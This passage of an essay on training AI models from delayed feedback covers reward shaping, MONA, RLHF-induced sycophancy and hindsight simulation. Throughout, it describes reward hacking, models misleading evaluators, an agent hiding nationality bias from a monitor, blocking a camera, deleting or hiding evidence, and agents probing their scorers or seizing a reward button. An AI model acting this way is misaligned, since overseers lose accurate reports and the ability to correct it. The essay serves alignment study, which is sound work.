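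| Repair the date formats | The owner, in part | 3 April turned into 4 March |
| Merge duplicates | The owner, for customers they know | Two strangers who share a name |
| Carry over contact permissions | The owner or a program, using the old system | Conflicting permissions in merged records |
| Run a trial import | A program | Mistakes that produce no error message |
| Compare a sample | The owner, in part | Fields that nobody compared |
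| Run the full import | A program | Orders placed during the import |
| Switch off the old system | Nobody, without judging the earlier steps | Any earlier mistake |

Programs could easily check four of the steps, and the owner could judge the fields and permissions fairly well by comparing the new system with the old one. If they caught and corrected every mistake in those six steps, and the assistant got each of the other four right 90 percent of the time, the chance of a clean migration would rise from 35 to 66 percent.

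The remaining four are harder. Swapping the day and month turns 132 of the 365 dates in a year into a different valid date, so the owner can't spot those mistakes just by looking. The owner also can't tell whether two unfamiliar customers called J. Smith are the same person without contacting them. If the owner guesses, the assistant will learn to match the guesses.

The steps also can't be judged fully separately. Suppose a customer agreed to receive advertising in one record and refused it in another. The assistant could merge the records correctly and copy a permission correctly, but still send advertising to someone who had refused it. A judge who looked at either step alone would approve it. Switching off the old system depends even more on the rest of the work, since whether it was right depends almost entirely on the other nine steps.

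Finally, the list may be incomplete. If the staff keep entering orders in the old system during the full import, those orders may never reach the new one. The assistant could carry out all ten steps correctly, and a customer could still phone weeks later about a missing order. To prevent this, someone would have had to add an eleventh step telling the staff to stop taking orders until the import finished.

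## Can steps be rewarded without changing the goal?

Even if the developer adds the missing eleventh step and finds an accurate judge for every step of the migration, rewarding the steps can still go wrong. If the assistant earns a point whenever a trial import runs without errors, it can earn more by running trial imports all week than by finishing the job. This can happen even though the judge scores every import correctly, because a high total doesn't require a finished migration.

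In the best-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). They rewarded the agent for moving closer to the goal, and it learned to ride in circles without ever arriving, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy recount in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026). If a lap takes the bicycle ten metres closer to the goal and then ten metres away, and moving away isn't penalised, the agent is rewarded for ten metres of progress on every lap.

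OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but it earned reward for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, and DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of how shaping can change which policy is best.

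Both agents found rewards and worked out which actions produced them, so neither exploration nor credit assignment was the problem. They learned good policies for the rewards they received, and those rewards favoured going in circles.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as how near the bicycle is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

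F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, and has to pay the gain back if it returns. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes the best policy, whatever potential the designer chooses.

To see why, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting each for its delay:

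[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The terms for every later state except the last cancel in the same way, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the task, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The agent can't affect where it starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

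In a simple example, a migration has three states. At the start, all the records are in the old system. The assistant can run a trial import to reach the trial state. From there it can complete the migration for a reward of 1, or wipe the test data and return to the start. With γ = 0.9, the totals are as follows.

| Reward | Run the trial, then finish | Repeat the trial forever |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 0.9 | 0 |
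| Plus 0.5 for each trial | 1.4 | 2.63 |
| Plus F, with Φ = 0.5 in the trial state and 0 elsewhere | 0.9 | 0 |

The simple bonus makes repeating the trial the better policy. With F, the trial adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and leaving the trial state subtracts 0.5 whatever the assistant does next. Discounted by one step, that penalty is also 0.45, so F adds up to zero over each repetition.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward, apart from one that only rescales all the rewards, could make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Progressive point matching relies on a similar cancellation, because it rewards increases in the number of reasoning points. However, the model keeps its points at the end, so the method needed a separate argument about the best policy.

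F gives the assistant a signal after its first trial import, before it has ever completed a migration. The best potential would be the highest total reward obtainable from each state, which is 0.9 at the start, 1 in the trial state and 0 at the end. Each right move would then earn 0 overall, and going back from the trial state would immediately earn −0.19, so an assistant that looked only one step ahead could choose correctly. But the designer must already know these values for every state to write down this potential.

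Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that this kind of shaping amounts to giving the learner prior knowledge. A learner that receives F makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potential added to its estimates of how good each action is. Pretraining plays a comparable role for language models, though nobody has to specify that knowledge as a number for each state.

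For a records migration, a designer could use the share of records that a program finds intact in the new system as the potential. Choosing a potential for a year of advice on a difficult decision is much harder, because a client who is more doubtful after a month may be closer to a good decision or further from one. A poor choice would leave the best policy unchanged, but it could lead the learner in an unhelpful direction for a long time, and real training runs stop well before they reach the best policy.

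Potential-based shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. If that reward is the owner's rating on handover day, the best policy with shaping is still the one that most impresses the owner that day. Shaping can therefore help a learner reach a goal that someone has already specified, but "be helpful" still lacks such a specification.

### When people's choices mix means and ends

Developers could try to learn the specification from people's choices, as RLHF does. Marklund and colleagues show how this can produce the same fault as the boat's targets without anyone deciding to reward intermediate steps. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health but an assistant assumes she likes the taste, it will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier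 ice cream.

In their formal setting, r(s) is the reward a person really gets from being in state s, and the aim is the highest average reward per step over an unlimited time. V*(s) is the value of the state, meaning the total reward the person can expect from there onwards under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. A means to an end has a high value but little or no reward of its own. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from shifting and rescaling, it is a mixture:

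r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

The number β, which lies above 0 and goes up to 1, is the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental goal, the means, has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on.
- The terminal goal, the end, has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state.

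Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while the circuit earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent trained on this reward stays at the instrumental goal forever.

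Even slight conflation has this effect, and with these numbers a β of just over 2 percent is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the policy that looks best earns −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also show how ordinary reward learning could produce the mixture. The method that taught the simulated robot to do backflips assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In the model Marklund and colleagues use, people also consider where the clip leaves the agent:

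appeal of a clip = rewards during the clip + V*(final state)

Suppose people only compare one-move clips that start from the same state. The two clips then differ only in the state they reach, and people judge that state by its value. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, so β is 1. Longer clips produce some mixture of reward and value.

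V*, the highest obtainable reward, is the ideal potential for shaping but is harmful when the learned reward resembles it. Shaping gives reward for changes in potential, so an agent that stays where it is gets nothing (at γ = 1). With a learned reward that resembles V*, the agent is rewarded for every step it spends in a promising state. Marklund and colleagues note that a reward based on the gain or loss in value from each action also preserves the best policy. However, in earlier experiments they cite, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this one.

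The evidence from real agents is suggestive. In a 2018 study, researchers trained agents on Atari games with reward models learned from people. In one video from the study, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge gets high learned reward as it climbs a ladder towards the key, then stays on the top rung. People had presumably approved of climbing the ladder because it leads to the key. The agent did not finish the level even though its reward was now dense.

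Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward model trained on people's choices between transcripts would probably reward these short successes. But a cured patient no longer needs the therapist and provides no further reward, so the system could earn the most reward by asking for one minute of restraint again and again.

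The result about comparing single moves applies beyond the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues prove only for that example that conflation leads to the worst outcome. They also say that real reward models are unlikely to fit their exact definition. Agents are most vulnerable to conflation when the end is rare or comes only once and the means are easy to repeat. A developer who noticed endless trial imports could reward only one or set a time limit. But Marklund and colleagues worry that the agent would then switch to another means that would also need fixing.

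### Rewarding the next step and nothing after it

An agent can collect step rewards in a loop only if training makes it care about later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that concern. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and training works like this:

1. The agent takes a step, such as writing a plan or merging some records.
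2. It receives any immediate reward r_I that the step earns.
3. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task and gives an approval reward r_A, without seeing what the step actually leads to.
4. Training makes the step more or less likely according to r_I + r_A alone. Rewards for later steps have no effect on it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the fourth stage would also credit the step with the rewards that followed. With MONA, a step can still serve a long plan, but the overseer has to provide the foresight.

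MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to cheat. For example, an assistant might first delete the old records, so that the owner has nothing to compare the new ones with, and later receive a good rating. Ordinary training rewards the deletion because of the rating that follows. Under MONA, the reward for the deletion depends only on what the overseer thinks of it at the time. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the deletion is part of a trick, as long as it seems less useful than an honest alternative.

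Approval serves as the ideal potential. If it always equals the highest reward obtainable from the next state, an agent that looks one step ahead follows the best policy. If it equals what a human expert could achieve from there, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Looking only one step ahead also avoids the trap in the three-state example. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the terminal goal has a value about 99.0 higher than the common state, and the instrumental goal about 97.1 higher. An agent that chooses the next state with the higher value moves on to the terminal goal, but an agent that adds up the same values over time would stay.

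Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In each, both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in how many earlier steps each reward reinforced.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the code. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, and the code was scored on how many of the model's own tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program did sort the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests.

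In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored more. The ordinary agent's summaries never named a nationality, but they described the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

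When a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, the agent used tone instead. It still did so when the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded such mentions, so the penalty may not have taught the agent to hide it. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole earned 1 point, and a camera ended the attempt when it detected one going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in only one box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in both, but the MONA agent didn't. MONA training removed this behavior even when the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera.

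In the grid, as the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, which made cheating more likely. Without approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed to do the task at all. This is the sparse-reward problem, and MONA relies on the overseer to solve it.

### What approval can't do

MONA does not prevent an agent from cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. Flattering the user may also take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such cheating is easier to detect than cheating spread over several steps, and they advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

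Filan asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, in a podcast interview why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since these can be correct. Lindner answered that the model scoring the tests probably also gave higher scores to more thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He considers this preference realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. The researchers had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The experiment therefore depended on an overseer with somewhat better judgement than its instructions required.

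Filan also raised an objection from Ngo, who had criticised myopic training in 2020. An overseer approves of a step by imagining where it leads, and can imagine wrongly in a way that favours the agent. For instance, the opening of a book might persuade its reader that the rest will be excellent when it will actually be propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues agree that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the person giving approval.

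Checking what a step leads to before rewarding it brings back the original problem. In the loan task, the researchers tried approving each summary based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to sway that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. This finding raises a problem for proposals to withhold reward until the result is certain.

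MONA can also reduce performance, which Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Overseers would probably not have approved of the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. The researchers' experiments don't measure this loss, because none includes a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. Two of the three experiments had only two steps, so they also provide little evidence about long tasks. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think monitoring and repairing rewards is enough for those.

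Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considered a similar idea before MONA was named. His post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* discusses a version by Karnofsky in which an AI system proposes a step, people audit some proposals, and training never uses what happens after a step is carried out. Unlike Ought's version, it doesn't require people to follow the system's reasoning. The system could think privately for five hours before proposing an email, as long as it had no contact with the outside world while thinking.

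Byrnes grants that this solves one problem. If training never uses real consequences, it can't reinforce gaining money or influence because it happened to improve a system's results. But he doubts that this approach prevents a system from acquiring long-term aims in other ways. To predict what auditors will approve, a system has to think about the future, and a desire for certain futures may help it do well in audits. Training would then strengthen that desire. In an unfamiliar situation, the system might act on the desire against the auditors' wishes, and they could correct it too late.

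Byrnes also expects the loss in performance to be "super high" once systems are powerful enough to transform society, though he allows that it may be zero or negative today. He asks readers to imagine writing an email while believing that the world will end just before they press "send", and that their boss will then judge them on the email alone. They would care how the email looked but not whether anyone answered it. He argues that even lazy or disloyal employees don't think this way, because they expect to live with some of the consequences. He thinks a system judged this way would also avoid steps that depend on a lot of context, unless auditors were willing to put in about as much effort as redoing the project would take.

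These doubts rest partly on his expectation that future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement and plan with a model of the world. He says they may not be relevant to readers who expect something else. In January 2025 he added a note that the idea was now also called MONA, and in September he put the name in the title. In these updates he connects his argument to the newer work but doesn't respond to its experiments.

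### Whose mistakes become the goal?

In the migration, how much is lost by using MONA depends on what the owner can understand in advance. The owner may not have thought of stopping new orders during the full import, but will probably approve if the assistant proposes it and explains that orders could otherwise go missing. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain its step before the overseer judges it, although they warn that this makes it easier to win approval dishonestly. The loss would be greater for a step whose benefit nobody could explain until customers had used the new system for a month.

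The owner's mistakes matter more under MONA than under potential-based shaping. Suppose the owner believes that a shorter customer list is always better. With shaping, the developer uses the length of the list as a potential. The assistant may merge too many entries early in training, but complaints about lost orders still determine which policy is best. If the developer instead uses the owner's belief as approval under MONA, those complaints don't affect the reward for merging, so the assistant learns to merge too much and further training doesn't correct it.

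Feedback on steps can therefore make it easier to find successes and locate mistakes, but someone has to know which steps are right. In school mathematics, people often know, and labels on individual steps have helped models choose better solutions. A developer who can't wait a year to see whether advice was good would need an overseer who can judge it in the first week. Few people can, which is largely why the year's delay is a problem.

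## Should feedback wait until the real result is known?

A developer who doesn't trust anyone to judge advice in the first week could wait until the end of the year and reward the assistant based on what happened. But such feedback is scarce. In the records migration, results take weeks to arrive, and some owners will never report them.

Whether to wait depends on whether the early ratings are wrong at random or consistently, as with judgements of single steps. Suppose half of all migrations succeed, and a same-day rating matches the real result 75 percent of the time, with mistakes made at random. Each rating carries about 0.19 bits of information about the real result, so five or six ratings provide roughly as much information as one accurate late verdict. Since ratings are much easier to collect, the developer should probably use them.

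But suppose the mistakes are consistent because owners again favour shorter customer lists. When the assistant merges duplicates carefully, 60 percent of owners approve on the day and 90 percent of migrations turn out clean. When it merges hastily, 80 percent approve and only 60 percent turn out clean.

| Feedback on each method | Method that usually comes out ahead | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 20 same-day ratings | Hasty | About 89% |
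| 100 same-day ratings | Hasty | Over 99% |
| 20 late verdicts | Careful | About 98% |

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

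The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had only faint warning signs before the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. It finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

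In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blames the model's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promises to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The company had plenty of ratings, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published no measurements with this account, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The testers had doubts before the release, but the company gave more weight to quantitative feedback. Two days of wider use were enough to confirm the problem, so OpenAI didn't need to wait months to find it.

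### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already provided experimental evidence of this problem. The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program. The researchers could check these judgements against answers agreed by people with no time limit, and against an average of 34 tests per program.

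Evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One learned from human evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

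| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong (%) | Wrong outputs that people accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. People spent as long on the trained models' output as on the original models', or slightly longer, so they were not being lazy.

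The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence. It also argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator thought of.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for output that was actually correct. The models were then correct more often, and people's tendency to accept wrong output grew much less than with the flawed rewards. But when the model answered questions, its explanations were generally unconvincing and left people unsure, because rewarding correct answers doesn't teach a model to explain them well.

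These models are small and old by current standards, and judges with more time might have done better. The judges already had the passage in front of them, so they could learn the truth without waiting for anything to happen in the outside world. Waiting for better feedback can therefore mean giving a judge more time to check.

### Simulating the wait

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to give judges the benefit of hindsight without the delay. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They start from the observation that advice is useful because of its consequences, so anyone who rates it immediately has to predict them. The assistant can influence that prediction. In simplified form, they compare two quantities:

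foresight value = average of U over the outcomes the judge expects

hindsight value = average of U over the outcomes a world model generates

Here U is the total reward the user gets from what happens after the conversation, and the world model is another language model that predicts consequences. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the judge more hopeful. It can't raise the hindsight value that way if the world model's beliefs don't depend on what the assistant said, for example because the developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

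The main test is a simulated shop:

1. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't.
2. The customer asks the chatbot for information, then buys one product or none.
3. The world model generates the outcome, such as whether the television turned out to have 8K resolution.
4. The judge rates the service.

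With immediate feedback, the judge skips the third step. Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.67.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the customer, the world and the judge. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained with PPO. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1.

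| When the judge rates | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the customers bought a product without the feature they needed, but they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. Even the less accurate simulation in the last row removed most of the harm.

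The researchers then tested a newer pair of chatbots on 200 people. Immediate ratings averaged 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The real benefit was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rates, based on whether buyers would return the product, were 64 and 23 percent. The immediate ratings alone would have given no reason to prefer the second chatbot, which was the honest one.

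Training with hindsight also helped outside the shop. It raised average accuracy on a set of tests for invented facts from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered accuracy to 0.43.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward deception, but hindsight is easy to simulate in a shop. The outcome that matters is whether the product has a listed feature, and the customer finds out as soon as it arrives. Liang and colleagues say that multi-stage processes may need more elaborate simulations.

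They also prove that ratings approach those of a judge with unlimited hindsight as the number of simulated steps, N, increases. Cutting the simulation off after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, getting this error below 0.01 takes 65 steps at γ = 0.9 and 916 at γ = 0.99. So the more the distant future matters, the longer the simulation has to run. The formula also leaves out any mistakes the simulator makes.

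Keeping the simulator away from the conversation stops the assistant from persuading it, but training can still exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts that customers never complain about lost contact permissions, training on its predictions won't reward the assistant for preserving them. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the same training helped or failed depending on the simulated user, which suggests that such errors matter. A simulation also can't supply facts that nobody recorded, such as whether two customers called J. Smith are the same person.

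### A button to press when you are sure

In a book chapter, David Silver and Richard Sutton, pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose that future agents learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards that come from real results. An agent that helps someone learn Spanish might be rewarded based on exam results, and one that improves someone's fitness based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would use the user's satisfaction to adjust how it combines these measurements.

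Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that an agent could game all of these measures. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. Adjusting how the measures are combined wouldn't help if every combination rewarded something dangerous. Developers can currently fix such faults by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction and hide what it is doing.

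A commenter on the post suggested that developers would have to solve much of this problem just to make AI more capable, because flawed rewards produce papers and code that look good but don't work, and nobody can build a very capable system that way. If so, developers would build some of the tools for alignment while working on capability.

Byrnes answered that the commenter was confusing reward hacking with an inability to learn from sparse rewards. The user could wait to press the button that rewards the AI until they were sure the paper was right or the code worked. If they regretted pressing it, an undo function could reverse the resulting changes to the network. He granted that waiting makes rewards sparser, but he regards learning from sparse rewards as a matter of capability, not alignment. He expects researchers to solve it on the way to general AI because general AI requires it.

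The commenter objected that waiting for people to judge the work gives up most of the value of automation. Human judgment is slow and expensive, and relying on it limits the AI to work that human experts can assess. An AI that does 90 percent of a job and needs people to grade the rest is worth far less than one that does the whole job.

In reply, Byrnes imagined giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make money. The owner will press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion, but only after spending a year checking for lawbreaking and other tricks. The AI does all the work, and the owner doesn't need to understand how, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

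Byrnes doesn't think this is safe. He compares the button to an addictive drug that only the owner can make. The AI obeys to get the next dose, until it can take over the supply. He expects the method to make money but not to produce sound alignment research, because people often accept wrong arguments about alignment and the AI would earn its reward by convincing them. The commenter thinks checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one, and calls this their biggest disagreement.

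### Learning from a result or working towards it

The billion-dollar example would be a poor way to teach business to an AI because the feedback is too slow. The button press comes at least a year after the seed money, so a developer could use the results to update the policy at most ten times in a decade, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates. Money would be less of a problem. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, the seed money would come to $100 million per success, which is cheap for a return of $1 billion.

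Byrnes's example therefore depends on the kind of AI that the moon-landing reply had in mind, which already knows how to build a company and only needs a reason to do it. The example mostly requires planning towards feedback the AI already expects, whereas the original argument about helpfulness concerns learning what to do from feedback that arrives late. A system could become very good at pursuing distant rewards while developers still had no efficient way to use those rewards to teach it.

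His forecast has some support, since language models already learn from one reward after tens of thousands of tokens, and the tasks they can complete have grown much longer. But most of this evidence comes from tasks that a program can check quickly. The claim that general AI requires the ability is also close to true by definition, if general AI means a system that can carry out long projects. We can't infer from it when the difficulty will end, or whether developers will solve it by training on late results or by finding a way to train without them.

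Flawed rewards can hold back capability, as the commenter says. Wen and colleagues' models became more persuasive without getting better at their tasks, and DeepSeek limited training on its preference reward to avoid reward hacking. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to improve their rewards.

Still, that reason applies only to failures that someone notices and minds. If the assistant fails to honor a customer's refusal to have their data shared, the customer may never find out. The owner would press the button after a month without complaints and never regret it. Better rewards for capability could fail to prevent such harms, so I would not count on them to produce alignment as a by-product.

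The objection about lost automation is stronger for some tasks than others. Waiting for customers to phone takes time but hardly any work. Checking for tricks takes work, and it takes more as the AI gets better at hiding them. In the billion-dollar example, the owner's year of checks could use up much of the human labour that the AI saved.

### Did the difficulty keep anyone safe?

If Byrnes is right, learning from sparse feedback will eventually stop being hard, and that will remove a limit on systems with the wrong goals as well as on helpful ones. An agent that can't connect a reward with an action it took a thousand steps earlier can't learn long schemes by trial and error, and MONA deliberately imposes a similar limit. Unguided search works badly, which also gives some reassurance to people who argue that training needs guidance and is therefore more predictable.

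However, this protection depends on cheating also being hard to discover. Suppose an assistant completes a migration honestly once in 1,000 attempts and fools the owner once in 100. About 91 percent of the rewarded attempts are then cheats, so training will mostly reinforce cheating. If the assistant could do the job honestly half the time and still fooled the owner once in 100 attempts, only about 2 percent of the rewarded attempts would be cheats. Making honest success harder to reach can therefore make an agent more likely to learn to cheat.

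Pretrained models also don't have to discover deception by chance, because their training data describes it. Late results are scarce, which gives developers a reason to use quick ratings, and these reward flattery within a single reply. The difficulty of learning from sparse feedback probably did keep some agents from learning long schemes, but it didn't prevent short tricks, and it hindered learning useful long plans just as much.

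### Real results can be faked

Waiting helps only if the AI can't control what the judge eventually sees. An assistant with access to the firm's email could mark complaints as spam, and after a month without seeing any, the owner would conclude that the migration had succeeded. A longer wait allows more accurate evidence to appear, but also gives the assistant more time to interfere.

Agents already target the systems that score them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That scorer was a program rather than a person waiting a year to give feedback, but bank balances and complaint logs are also computer records that a capable agent may be able to reach.

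Byrnes accepts that the button is vulnerable. He suggests that a developer could keep it in an underground bunker with no network connection, which he thinks would delay the AI from seizing it but not stop it forever. The undo function has limits as well. OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT to the earlier GPT-4o, but the rollback couldn't reverse anything people had done on the flattering version's advice. In December 2025, Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* still treated it as an open question what reward, if any, would make an AI care about people's welfare for its own sake.

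For the records migration, the developer could train mainly on same-day ratings and use a small number of late results to check whether those ratings predict clean migrations. In the example of careful and hasty merging, 20 late results for each method would usually be enough to show that the owners were rewarding the wrong one. But the developer would have to collect those results directly from customers, through a channel that the assistant could not read or change.
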